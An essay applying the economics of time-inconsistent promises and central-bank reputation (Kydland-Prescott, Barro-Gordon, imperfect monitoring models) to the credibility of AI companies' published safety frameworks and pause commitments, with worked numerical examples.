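# Why reputation makes inflation promises credible and may not do the same for AI safety

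## Why promises about future policy are hard to believe

In economics and political science, a plan is time-inconsistent if it is best for a policymaker when announced but stops being best once other people have acted on it. Those people can often see the change coming, so they have reason to doubt the announcement from the start. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the problem its modern form in 1977, one of the two contributions that won them the 2004 Nobel prize in economics. Their best-known example is a government that promises low inflation. AI companies face a similar problem with the promises they now publish about how they will handle models capable of serious harm.

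### A promise of low inflation

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) criticized a planning method that economists had borrowed from engineering. Under this method, which economists call discretion, the planner repeatedly looks at the current situation and picks the best action from there on. This works well for steering a rocket, whose path depends only on what the pilot has done so far, but badly for governing people, because what they do today depends partly on what they expect the government to do tomorrow.

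One of their examples is a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built houses, but where dams and levees would be worth their cost once houses were there. A government could announce that it will never build the levees, and if people believed it, they would settle elsewhere. But a sensible buyer knows that the government will want to protect a whole town once it exists. So people build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

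Promises about inflation have the same problem. A central bank announces that prices will hold steady next year, and workers and employers believe it and sign contracts with modest pay rises. Once the contracts are signed, the bank can loosen policy and let prices rise. Wages then buy less than both sides expected, so labour becomes cheaper for firms and they hire more people. Unemployment falls for a while, and a little inflation does little damage when it starts from zero, so the bank's best move is to break its promise.

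Wage negotiators understand this as well as the bankers do. Next time, they ask for raises large enough to cover the inflation they expect, whatever the bank announces. This puts the bank in a worse position. If it holds prices steady, the high wages make labour expensive and people lose their jobs. If it lets prices rise as everyone expects, the inflation surprises no one, so unemployment stays where it was.

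Suppose, for illustration, that unemployment is normally 5 percent, the central bank wants 4, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point. The bank wants to minimize a loss equal to the square of the gap between unemployment and its 4 percent target, plus a quarter of the square of inflation. If wage-setters expect no inflation, the bank does best by producing 0.8 percent, which lowers unemployment to 4.2 percent and cuts the loss by four fifths compared with producing no inflation. If they expect 0.8 percent, the bank does best by producing 1.44 percent. Expected and actual inflation keep rising in this way until both reach 4 percent, where the bank no longer gains by producing more than wage-setters expect. Unemployment is then back at 5 percent, and the loss is five times what it would be if wage-setters believed a promise of zero inflation and the bank kept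 it.

The model behind these numbers comes from the background paper to the 2004 prize, *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004). In this model, policymakers who care a great deal about unemployment and little about inflation end up with higher inflation and no less unemployment. This offered an explanation for the 1970s, when governments in many countries repeatedly said they would bring inflation down and failed.

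Even honest and competent policymakers can have trouble making believable promises. Kydland and Prescott argued that policymakers should not have discretion, but not because "they are stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, explained that the result was surprising because citizens have always complained about greedy rulers and conflicts of interest, but this problem appears even in a society of identical households. Credibility is the degree to which others expect a promisor to keep a promise, and the bank lacks it even though it wants what the public wants.

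### Rules, delegation and reputation

Economists usually discuss three remedies. A binding rule takes the later choice away. Kydland and Prescott, for example, suggested that Congress legislate monetary policy rules that would take effect only after a two-year delay. Delegation gives the choice to an independent body. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff developed the idea that the head of this body should ideally dislike inflation more than the average citizen does. Reputation, which is what others expect of an actor because of its past conduct, leaves the choice with the policymaker but discourages breaking a promise, since people who have seen one broken will be slower to trust the next.

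Each remedy has drawbacks. A rule simple enough to bind is often too simple to cope with an oil shock or a banking crisis. Delegation has a better record. Kovner (2026), in *Resisting the Siren Song of Easy Money*, compares it to Odysseus having his crew tie him to the mast, and notes that studies from the 1990s linked independent central banks to lower inflation without worse output or employment. New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom drew on this research when they reformed their central banks. The discussion below focuses on reputation, which depends least on law. Economists such as Robert Barro and David Gordon first worked out this remedy for a central bank that nobody else constrains, and an AI company is in a similar position.

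### What AI developers promise

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are prominent examples. These companies repeatedly decide whether to train a more capable model, whether to let customers or their own staff use it (deployment), and which safeguards to add beforehand. Safeguards include filters against dangerous requests and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, which a thief could copy. When the safeguards are not ready, the companies must also decide whether to pause.

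A safety framework is a developer's published policy on these decisions. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the typical promise as an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place or delay deployment, development or both. The primer's main example is a model that could walk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. The developer should not deploy such a model, or even store it, until it can make sure that determined users cannot extract that help and that terrorists cannot steal the weights.

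The first AI safety framework appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risk down. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, found twelve companies with published frameworks. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, though the count predates Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge in February 2026. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the company will not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks, and at the "Critical" threshold it requires safeguards even during development.

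From July 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments, eventually from 15 companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) groups the commitments under product safety, security and public trust. The frameworks that followed are more specific, but they are still mostly promises that a company makes and can revise. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates. California's Senate Bill 53 does require large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but the clause that METR quotes refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", which appears to let the developer choose them. In January 2025 an executive order revoked the previous administration's federal AI safety requirements.

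### When a safety promise falls due

A company makes a safety promise early, when the promise requires little of it. According to the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 primer, even the best models were not close to the weapons threshold it described. The primer presented this as an advantage, because people who thought the danger remote could also agree to the commitment, expecting it to require little beyond running tests. Similarly, a central bank loses nothing when it announces in December that inflation will be low next year.

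The company has to keep its promise much later, at an awkward moment. It has paid to train a model that crosses the threshold, and that model is probably the most capable product it has ever had to sell. A rival may be about to release something as good, or may have already done so. The safeguards need another three months. Under its framework the company should wait, but every commercial consideration favors releasing the model now. The temptation is what the company would gain at that moment by breaking its promise, and it is large because the model is so capable, which is also why the promise matters.

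In November 2026, Anthropic gave a rough measure of what a company loses by waiting when it moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as a precaution and not a response to an incident, so no threshold had forced it, but a forced delay would bring the same kind of losses. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He also wrote of "costly delays" in launching models, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

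Competition makes promises harder to keep over time. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI governance, argues that voluntary commitments are under steady pressure because companies can undercut rivals by spending less on safety, and once one lowers its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. Developers recognize the problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", and hoped that companies could be brought to compete on safety instead. According to the Carnegie Endowment's primer, voluntary pledges are useful for early experiments but should not be relied on to restrain companies for long when there is a great deal of money to be made. The primer also suggested that early frameworks could include an escape clause, which would release a company if a competitor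 without such commitments came close to building more capable models. This may be sensible, since a careful company that falls far behind can do little to protect the public, but it also excuses the company in the very situation in which the public would most want the promise to hold.

### Who is listening

A central bank makes its inflation promise to one audience that matters, the people who set wages and prices. In the AI case, the company makes the promise, in practice through its chief executive and board, and it has several audiences. The public decides how much risk it will tolerate before demanding a halt. Customers build products on the company's models. Governments decide whether to legislate or let the industry regulate itself. Employees, many of whom could work elsewhere, decide whether to join or stay. Rivals decide whether restraint would lose them the market. All of them act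 on the promise before the company has to keep it, and most of what they give the company is hard to take back quickly.

Since Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, its audience has also included investors, who may want something different. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter essay, reports that the company's share prospectus had already mentioned a delay to training in its risk section, with a warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Eleven days after the listing, Amodei presented the delay to the public as a step toward greater safety, a description compatible with the one in the prospectus.

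The parallel with inflation is not exact. In Kydland and Prescott's story, the bank gains from breaking its promise only because people believed it. Once wage-setters stop believing, they ask for higher wages, and the gain disappears. An AI developer gains revenue and market position from an early release whether or not anyone trusted its framework. Part of the temptation depends on trust, since a company that has already persuaded a government to shelve a bill has less to lose by changing course. But much of it arises simply because the promise has become expensive to keep. Wage-setters can also protect themselves by negotiating contracts that assume high inflation. A member of the public who expects an AI company to break its word has no comparable protection against the accident that might follow.

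This makes the case for a binding rule stronger for AI than for inflation, and Amodei has asked for one. Mathur reports that Amodei's proposals of November 2026 include mandatory outside testing and regulators with the power to block the release, or even the training, of models whose risks they judge unacceptable. Until legislators pass such a rule, the company both sets the standard and judges whether it has met it. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said he could extend the training delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts.

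That leaves the company's record. The experience of central banks suggests that a record can matter a great deal. According to Money and Banking's primer *Time Consistency*, American inflation averaged 5.2 percent a year from 1965 to 1989 and 2.0 percent from 1990 until the primer's publication, and after 1990 swings in the price of oil stopped moving the public's expectations. Better institutions surely explain some of this, as does reputation. AI developers have a much shorter record, but they do have one. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

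Promises may be the wrong basis for judging an AI company. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests that the credibility of a company's commitments may be hard to assess, because the tasks are complex and hard to evaluate, and proposes judging its trustworthiness by how it conducts its ordinary business. But this also relies on past conduct. Can a track record make an AI developer's next promise believable to people who cannot see inside the company, as years of low inflation can for a central bank?

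## How a record of low inflation can make a promise believable

The wage example ends when the central bank breaks its promise. Real central banks have to set policy again the following year, and the people they misled will remember. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) found that the fear of losing public trust can hold a bank to a promise of low inflation even when no law does. In their model, however, that fear cannot hold the bank to a promise of zero inflation.

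### The gain from breaking a promise

The bank in this model chooses inflation once per period, here a year, and each year has a cost:

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is actual inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they signed their contracts, and a and b are positive numbers. The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows with the square of inflation, so 4 percent does four times as much harm as 2 percent. The second term is the benefit of unexpected inflation, which lowers unemployment and reduces the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon calculated that one point of unexpected inflation in 1981 would have cut the real value of American public debt by about $10 billion, more than the Federal Reserve earned that year by creating money.

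Once people have signed their contracts, the bank takes πᵉ as given. Each extra point of inflation then brings a benefit of b and does additional harm of aπ, so the bank raises inflation until the two are equal, at π = b/a. Suppose that b/a is 6 percent. Under discretion, inflation is then 6 percent whatever people expect. In the earlier example the bank's best choice rose with expectations, but here it doesn't, because each point of surprise is worth the same amount. People can work this out, so they expect 6 percent, and the bank gets no benefit from surprise to offset the harm. If a is 1, which only fixes the units, b is 6 and the harm is 18 a year.

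If the bank could instead bind itself to zero inflation, people would expect zero and the cost would be zero. But if people expect zero and the bank is free to choose, it can produce 6 percent inflation, which does harm worth 18 and brings a benefit worth 36. The cost is then −18, so the temptation is 18.

### One year of distrust

In Barro and Gordon's model, people believe the bank's promise for this year if last year's inflation matched their expectations. Otherwise they expect 6 percent, and the bank can do no better than produce it. Inflation then matches their expectations, so they believe the promise again the following year.

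Economists call this a punishment, although nobody in the model sets out to punish the bank. In *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, Rogoff (1986) stressed that a single wage-setter cannot change the inflation rate. Each one tries to guess it correctly and would only hurt himself by guessing differently from the rest. The bank still suffers for its breach, because it has a loss of 18 in a year when it could have had no loss.

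Enforcement is the present value of what the bank loses later because it broke its promise. The discount factor q, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a loss of 1 a year from now. If q is 0.9, the enforcement is 0.9 × 18 = 16.2. The bank gains 18 by breaking a promise of zero inflation and loses 16.2, so it breaks the promise. Wage-setters can do the same calculation, so they never believe the promise. The same thing happens for any q below 1. Barro and Gordon note that a promise of zero might hold with a different cost function.

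The bank can do better by promising a little inflation. If it promises a rate π and people believe it, the two sides become:

temptation = (a/2)(b/a − π)²

enforcement = q(a/2)[(b/a)² − π²]

The table works these out for b/a = 6 percent.

| Promised inflation | Temptation | Enforcement if q = 0.9 | Enforcement if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.0 | 16.2 | 9.0 |
| 0.5% | 15.1 | 16.1 | 8.9 |
| 1% | 12.5 | 15.8 | 8.8 |
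| 2% | 8.0 | 14.4 | 8.0 |
| 4% | 2.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| 6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the promise from zero to 1 percent cuts the temptation by almost a third but barely changes the enforcement. This is because a little inflation does very little harm, so the bank still has nearly as much to lose by being distrusted, while it has less to gain from a surprise. The lowest promise that people can believe is the one at which the two sides are equal. The enforcement contains (b/a)² − π², which equals (b/a − π)(b/a + π). Dividing both sides by (b/a − π) leaves b/a − π = q(b/a + π), and so:

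π* = (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q)

Barro and Gordon call this the best enforceable rule. It is about 0.3 percent inflation when q = 0.9 and 2 percent when q = 0.5. Even the impatient bank gets most of the benefit of a binding law, since its loss at 2 percent inflation is 2 a year in these units, compared with 18 under discretion.

The discount factor, q, reflects both the policymaker's patience and the chance that the relationship with the public will continue. A policymaker who may lose the job next year cares less about next year's trust, so Barro and Gordon treat a chance that the relationship will end as a lower q. As q falls towards zero, the lowest inflation rate that the policymaker can credibly promise rises towards 6 percent, the rate under discretion. If everyone knows exactly when the relationship will end, the mechanism fails, because nothing deters a breach in the last year.

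### Breaking the rule in an emergency

Surprise inflation is more tempting in a war, when a government needs money, or in a recession, when it wants to create jobs, so Barro and Gordon also examined promises that vary with conditions. Suppose b/a is 9 percent in an emergency and 3 percent in a calm year, each is equally likely, and people have to sign contracts before they know which kind of year it will be. If the bank could bind itself, the best promise would be inflation of 3 percent in emergencies and −3 percent (falling prices) in calm years. With q = 0.9, the best promise that people can believe is 3.3 percent in emergencies and −2.7 percent in calm years.

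In calm years, the bank pushes prices down, probably causing a recession, even though nothing is wrong. If it aimed for zero inflation in those years instead, people would expect higher inflation on average, and surprise inflation would help the bank less in an emergency. Barro and Gordon describe the bank as investing in credibility when this does relatively little harm and spending it when it matters most.

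A promise with exceptions can therefore survive, but the model assumes that everyone learns afterwards how severe the emergency was. If only the bank could judge this, it would be tempted to call every year an emergency. The escape clause that the Carnegie Endowment suggested for AI safety frameworks has the same problem, because outsiders would need some way to confirm that a competitor was close to building more capable models.

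### How long distrust has to last

Barro and Gordon acknowledge that one year of distrust is an arbitrary choice. A "year" in their model is how long the bank can benefit from surprise inflation before people adjust, and there is no reason to expect people to forgive a breach after exactly that long.

The public could not forgive the bank immediately, however. If the bank could restore its reputation as soon as it lost it, breaking a promise would bring no later penalty. With nothing to enforce its promises, the bank could credibly promise only the 6 percent inflation that it would produce anyway.

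The longer distrust lasts after a broken promise, the lower the inflation promise people can believe. If it lasts two years and q is 0.9, the loss is (0.9 + 0.81) × 18, or about 31, which exceeds the temptation of 18, so people can believe a promise of zero. If q is 0.5, three years of distrust lower the best believable promise from 2 percent to 0.4 percent. Only permanent distrust lowers it to zero, because 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on reaches 1, making the loss equal to the temptation, only if the sum never ends.

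This reasoning implies that people should never again trust a bank that breaks its promise. Barro and Gordon compare this permanent distrust to capital punishment. In their basic model it has no drawback, because the bank never breaks a believable promise and so is never punished. It does have a drawback when luck also affects inflation, because people will then sometimes distrust a bank that did nothing wrong.

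How long distrust lasts in practice depends on what people remember. Grossman's *A Generic Model of Monetary Policy, Inflation, and Reputation* finds that how well reputation works depends critically on the public's memory and on the policymaker's prospects of staying in power. A public that forgets quickly, or a government that expects to lose power soon, weakens the enforcement in much the same way as a low q.

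### Learning what kind of policymaker this is

In the account so far, the public knows exactly what the bank wants. A breach therefore teaches people nothing about it, and they trust it again a year later although nothing about it has changed. Many people would instead describe reputation as what the public learns by watching the bank's conduct when it is unsure what sort of person runs the bank. *Inflation and Reputation* (Backus and Driffill, 1985) models a government's credibility in this way, using a method that the game theorists David Kreps and Robert Wilson had developed to study competition between firms.

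*Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information* (Barro, 1986) sets out a version in which the public consists of many separate people and there are two types of policymaker. A tough policymaker has made a commitment and always produces zero inflation. A weak one has the same goals but no way of committing, and would produce 6 percent inflation if nothing held it back. The public cannot tell which type it has, and starts by assigning some probability to the policymaker being tough. After a single year of high inflation, people know the policymaker is weak and expect 6 percent for as long as that policymaker stays.

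This gives the weak policymaker a reason to imitate the tough one, which requires producing zero inflation. In each year that the imitation succeeds, people expect little inflation and the economy avoids the loss of 18. Eventually the imitation stops being worthwhile. In the last year of the term, the weak policymaker has no future trust to protect, so it certainly inflates.

Suppose the term is ten years, policymakers discount the future at 10 percent a year, and the public initially puts the chance that the policymaker is tough at one in six. With b/a still at 6 percent, Barro's equations produce the following path, provided inflation has been zero in every earlier year.

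| Year | Public's probability that the policymaker is tough | Chance that a weak policymaker keeps inflation at zero | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 17% | 100% | 0% |
| 8 | 17% | 46% | 2.7% |
| 9 | 30% | 35% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 55% | 0% | 2.7% |

The weak policymaker keeps inflation at zero for seven years, and from year 8 it might inflate. In year 9 it can't be certain to inflate or certain not to, because either would give it a reason to do the opposite. If every weak policymaker kept inflation at zero in year 9, people would learn nothing from that year about which type they faced, and would expect 5 percent inflation in year 10. A weak policymaker would then gain little by waiting, and would rather inflate in year 9. If every weak policymaker inflated in year 9, zero inflation that year would prove that the policymaker was tough. People would then expect zero inflation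 in year 10, so a weak policymaker would do better to wait and surprise them.

A weak policymaker does equally well by inflating this year or waiting until next year if people expect inflation of 2.7 percent next year. Inflating this year gains 18. A policymaker who waits has a cost of −1.8 next year, which would be lower if people did not already expect some inflation. If the public already knows the policymaker is weak, next year's cost is 18. The difference is 19.8, which is worth 18 today at a discount rate of 10 percent.

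Few people would believe that a central banker decides by tossing a coin. In Rogoff's version of the model, many types of policymaker differ in how much they would lose by breaking a commitment. Each type has a definite year in which it would break its commitment, and only the public is unsure which year that is. The results are broadly similar.

For the first seven years, reputation keeps inflation and expected inflation at zero, though no law requires it. Driffill, in *Macroeconomic Policy Games with Incomplete Information*, describes this as a central result of his work with Backus and of Barro's work. He explains that the public's uncertainty about the government can lead it to keep inflation at zero for most of the game without a formal commitment. A longer term adds only years of zero inflation, so a twenty-year term would have seventeen of them before the risk begins. If the term has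 no end and the discount rate is below 100 percent, the weak policymaker never inflates, because the loss of its reputation would be permanent. Permanent distrust has the same effect in Barro and Gordon's model.

Yet during those seven years both types of policymaker behave the same way, so the public learns nothing and the probability that the policymaker is tough stays at 17 percent. A record of low inflation changes people's minds only once a weak policymaker would probably have broken it. From year 8 onwards people become more confident that the policymaker is tough, but a weak one also becomes more likely to let inflation rise, so expected inflation stays at 2.7 percent. If a tough policymaker keeps inflation at zero in those years, wages will be too high and there will probably be a recession. Barro called it "puzzling" that expectations don't fall. He also noted that people would look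 irrational because they would expect too much inflation year after year, but that their forecasts would be right on average because a weak policymaker would occasionally produce 6 percent.

A tough policymaker may be able to escape this by doing something that a weak one would not copy. Rogoff describes a result by John Vickers in which the tough type has no binding commitment but dislikes inflation more than most people do. It can begin by pushing prices down, which is painful. If the term is not too long, a weak policymaker would rather reveal itself than do the same. People then know which type they have and can believe a tough policymaker's promise, so it can return to low but positive inflation.

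### Doubts about the theory

Rogoff's main objection is that these models allow too many outcomes. In Barro and Gordon's model with one year of distrust and q = 0.9, people could believe any promise between 0.3 and 6 percent. That range changes with the length and severity of the distrust. For example, people might respond to a breach by expecting 7 percent inflation for a year instead of 6. The bank would go along with this, because lower inflation would only prolong the distrust. The bank's loss that year would be 24.5, or about 22 when discounted to the year before, which is enough to make a promise of zero believable. Rogoff did not find this especially plausible, but used it to show how little the theory rules out. In his words, such models "replace a cooperation problem with a coordination problem". The bank may be willing to keep a good promise if everyone expects it to, but it is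 unclear how millions of people would settle on the same expectation.

Barro and Gordon assume that the bank announces the best promise it can keep and that people believe it. Rogoff was "extremely uncomfortable" with the idea that announcements could have this effect, because a government has obvious reasons to make false ones. He thought people would pay more attention to announcements backed by concrete measures. For instance, a government could promise a fixed exchange rate and ensure that breaking the promise would also wreck a trade agreement. He pointed out that this changes the game, since it adds a new penalty on top of the loss of trust.

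He also found it implausible that people would react to a small breach as strongly as to a massive one, as they do in Barro and Gordon's model. It seems more natural for distrust to grow with the size of the breach. That assumption would rule out many of the possible outcomes, but it might rule out the good ones too.

The models in which people learn the policymaker's type have fewer possible outcomes, but they depend on what the public believed at the start. In the ten-year example, if people had given the policymaker a 60 percent chance of being tough, the weak type would have imitated the tough type until the final year. The theory doesn't explain where the starting belief comes from. Barro himself thought it a shortcoming that the approach relied on differences between individuals and not on institutions. *Credible Reforms* (2016) partly addresses the problem of starting beliefs by looking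 for a policy that is robust to what the public thinks. Under that policy, the policymaker gains reputation over time, with temporary setbacks, and almost certainly convinces the public in the end.

Economists also disagree about who the audience is. Backus and Driffill's companion paper, *Rational Expectations and Policy Credibility Following a Change in Regime* (1985), treats the private sector as a player with its own strategy, so both sides keep each other guessing until one learns enough about the other. Barro objected that this might suit a single trade union bargaining over a whole country's wages but not a large number of independent people. AI developers have both kinds of audience. A government deciding whether to pass a law can act strategically, but a member of the public forming an opinion about a company can do little more than guess.

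A more basic doubt is whether central bankers feel the temptation at all. In these models, the bank wants more employment than the economy would produce on its own. Rogoff points out that a bank without this aim has no reason to create surprise inflation, so people can believe its promise of low inflation without relying on its reputation. In *Optimal Discretion* (1999), Lengwiler and Orphanides, who worked at the Swiss National Bank and the Federal Reserve, dropped the assumption that price stability and full employment are fundamentally incompatible, to bring their model closer to those that economists use to evaluate actual policy.

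The story of the disguised policymaker may also describe a modern central bank poorly. A committee that votes, publishes its reasoning and answers questions from legislators would find it hard to hide its aims for seven years.

If these critics are right, the low inflation after 1990 is weaker evidence for reputation than it seems, because a bank that does not want to break its promise would keep it even without a reputation to protect. AI companies have an obvious commercial reason to release models early, so we could learn little about them from central bankers who felt no temptation to break their promises.

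Still, economists have not given up on reputation. In a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, Martinez Bruera, Caravello and Carrasco write that a central bank can bring inflation down with a smaller loss of output when the public believes it is committed to low inflation. Rogoff also thought it reasonable to suppose that reputation restrains governments to some degree, but he thought others were premature in using the theory to argue that legal limits on monetary policy were unnecessary.

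### What reputation needs in order to work

Central banks have five advantages that the models assume. A promise about AI safety would need the same advantages for reputation to make it believable in the same way.

1. The result reveals the decision. In Barro and Gordon's basic model, the bank controls inflation exactly, so anyone who sees 6 percent after a promise of 0.3 knows that the bank broke its word. If luck could also have produced the 6 percent, people would have to decide how much of it to blame on the bank.

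2. Results come often, and the game continues. The bank loses trust a year after a breach, which is soon enough to matter. If the year of distrust came ten years later, a bank with q = 0.9 would count the loss at about a third of its size, and the best promise people could believe would rise from 0.3 percent to 2.9. There also has to be a future in which the bank still needs to be trusted.

3. Everyone accepts one measure. Wage-setters compare the same inflation rate with the same promise and come to the same conclusion. They may argue about why inflation was high, but not about whether 6 percent is more than 0.3. Rogoff's coordination problem would be much harder to solve if each person judged the bank by a different standard.

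4. Outsiders see it. A measure is of little use if only the bank knows what it shows. Statistical agencies publish inflation figures regularly, and shoppers notice prices for themselves, so a central bank that breaks its promise cannot keep the breach secret for long.

5. Those who see a breach can make it costly. Wage-setters do this simply by asking for higher pay. They do not have to organize, pass a law or give anything up, because protecting themselves from inflation is also what hurts the bank.

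## When the result is only a noisy sign of the decision

Real central banks do not control inflation exactly, although Barro and Gordon assumed that they do. Oil prices jump, harvests fail and forecasters make mistakes, so prices can rise quickly even when the bank has done what it promised. People see a result that depends partly on chance and have to guess the bank's decision from it. Economists call this imperfect monitoring.

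### Why an honest bank sometimes loses trust

*Monetary policy games and the role of private information* (Canzoneri, 1985) studies a central bank that knows something the public does not. It starts with a familiar dispute in which the money supply grows faster than the Federal Reserve said it would. The Fed explains that it expects people to want to hold more money, so it has to create more to keep prices stable. Its critics reply that it is using inflation to create jobs. They cannot check the Fed's explanation, because only the Fed knows what it forecast.

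Suppose the Fed lets the money supply grow by 5 percent and says it expects the demand for money to grow by the same amount. Demand grows by only 2 percent, and prices rise by about 3 percent. An honest bank with a bad forecast would have produced this result, but so would a bank that expected 2 percent and wanted some inflation. Even a year later, when everyone knows how much demand grew, the public still can't tell what the Fed had expected.

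According to Atkeson and Kehoe (2001), in *The Advantage of Transparent Instruments of Monetary Policy*, Canzoneri was the first to explain bouts of high inflation with a theory that Edward Green and Robert Porter had developed for cartels. In Green and Porter's setting, which Levin (2006) describes in *Repeated Games II*, each firm chooses its output privately, and total output and the state of demand then determine a price that everyone sees. If the price is low, a firm may have cheated by producing too much, or demand may have been weak. The firms can choose a trigger price, and when the price falls below it, they all produce as much as they like for a while before limiting output again. Cheating makes these price wars more likely, so nobody cheats, but price wars still break out when demand is weak.

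The public can treat a central bank in the same way. People believe its promise as long as inflation stays below some cutoff. If inflation goes above it, they expect high inflation for a time. Sooner or later, bad luck will push inflation above the cutoff even when the bank is honest, and the bank will lose the public's trust.

This seems unfair, and people in the model know it is, because they can work out that the bank had good reason to keep its promise. But if they always forgave the bank on those grounds, it would no longer have a reason to keep the promise. As before, wage-setters are only trying to guess inflation correctly, not to punish anyone.

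### Where to draw the line

A low cutoff catches more breaches but also more honest banks. In the earlier example, b/a is 6 percent, q is 0.9 and the temptation to break a promise of zero inflation is 18. Suppose the bank either keeps this promise or aims for 6 percent, and luck then moves inflation up or down, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

| Cutoff | Chance of crossing it if the bank keeps its promise | Chance if the bank aims for 6% | Likelihood ratio | Average yearly loss to an honest bank |
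|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 9.1% | 75% | 8 | 2.5 |
| 6% | 2.3% | 50% | 22 | 0.9 |
| 8% | 0.4% | 25% | 66 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.04% | 9.1% | 213 | promise not believable |

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. Inflation above 8 percent is 66 times more probable if the bank broke its promise than if it kept it. The last column includes only the harm from undeserved distrust, not the harm that chance causes anyway.

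A short calculation gives that column. Call the chance of crossing the cutoff d if the bank breaks its promise and f if it keeps it, and let P be the present value of what the bank loses when people stop trusting it. Breaking the promise raises the chance of losing P by d − f, so people can believe the promise only if (d − f)P is at least as large as the temptation. The smallest P that works is therefore the temptation divided by d − f. An honest bank loses P with probability f each year, and its average loss is:

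loss = temptation × f/(d − f) = temptation/(L − 1)

where L is the likelihood ratio, d/f. The loss shrinks as the ratio grows. A cutoff of 8 percent misses three quarters of breaches, yet it is much cheaper for an honest bank than a cutoff of 4 percent, which catches three quarters of them. The distrust has to last longer to make up for the breaches that people miss. This works only up to a point. With a cutoff of 10 percent, a bank that breaks its promise has a 9 percent chance of being caught. Permanent distrust would cost it 162 in present value, and 9 percent of this is about 15, less than the temptation of 18.

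Business partners who cannot see each other's effort also rely on results that are much more probable after a breach to sustain cooperation. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, found that getting information sooner can make cooperation harder. When partners can see exactly what each other did, a lower interest rate, more frequent decisions and faster reports have equivalent effects. When they see only a noisy result, a lower interest rate still helps, but more frequent decisions and faster reports make cooperation harder if the interest rate is already low.

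Suppose an alarm sounds in half of the years when a bank cheats and in a tenth of the years when it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 5, so an honest bank loses, on average, an amount equal to a quarter of the temptation each year. Now suppose that nobody, including the bank, learns whether the alarm sounded until two years have passed, and that people withdraw their trust only if it sounded in both. This happens to an honest bank 1 percent of the time and to a bank that cheated once 5 percent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is still 5. Ignoring interest, the honest bank now loses that amount every two years instead of every year.

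The delay matters because a bank that learned after one year that the alarm had stayed silent could cheat the next year without risk. The scheme also needs a penalty ten times as large, so it works only when the promisor cares a lot about the future.

However people arrange the penalties, they cannot avoid the cost altogether. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) give a limit that holds in any repeated game. In the notation used here, it is:

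gain from a breach ≤ √[q/(1 − q) × detectability × variance of payoffs]

Detectability is how much a breach changes the odds of what others see. Variance is how much the promisor's fortunes rise and fall while everyone behaves as expected. If a breach hardly changes the odds, only large swings in an honest promisor's fortunes can deter it.

### Choosing a policy that people can see

A central bank could avoid much of this trouble by promising something the public can observe directly. In Atkeson and Kehoe's model, a government decides each period whether to control inflation through the exchange rate or through the growth of the money supply. The public can see the exchange rate but has to infer money growth from inflation. Under either policy, the government sets average inflation, and random shocks push actual inflation above or below it. These are foreign price shocks if the government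 uses the exchange rate and domestic shocks if it uses money growth.

If the government can bind itself, it should choose the policy with the smaller shocks, since a policy that is easy to watch has no added benefit. If it cannot bind itself, the exchange rate is better even when the shocks are the same size. People notice any breach at once and can respond to the breach itself. The government therefore keeps its promise, and people never have to carry out their threatened response. Inflation still moves around a low average, but nobody loses trust because of it.

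Under the money policy, inflation also starts low and stays low on average until a large shock pushes it above the cutoff. Wage-setters then expect high inflation, the government creates money faster than it would if it had no reputation to protect, and average inflation rises. This phase ends only when another shock pushes inflation above a second, higher cutoff. In the paper's illustration, a shock in period 4 starts a high-inflation phase that lasts from period 5 to period 7. The economy keeps switching at random between the two phases, even though the government always does what people expect.

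It seems odd that very high inflation should restore trust. But fear of the bad phase keeps the government honest in the good one, so the bad phase should be as unpleasant as possible, and the prospect of renewed trust gives the government a reason to create even more inflation than it otherwise would. Few people would say that inflation actually ends this way. Having two cutoffs also worsens the coordination problem Rogoff described, since millions of people would have to agree on both.

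Atkeson and Kehoe also found that the best response to high inflation is the same bad phase whether inflation is just above the cutoff or far above it. Rogoff had objected that people would surely not react as strongly to a small breach as to a massive one. In this model they should, because mild penalties deter less cheating for the same harm to an honest government.

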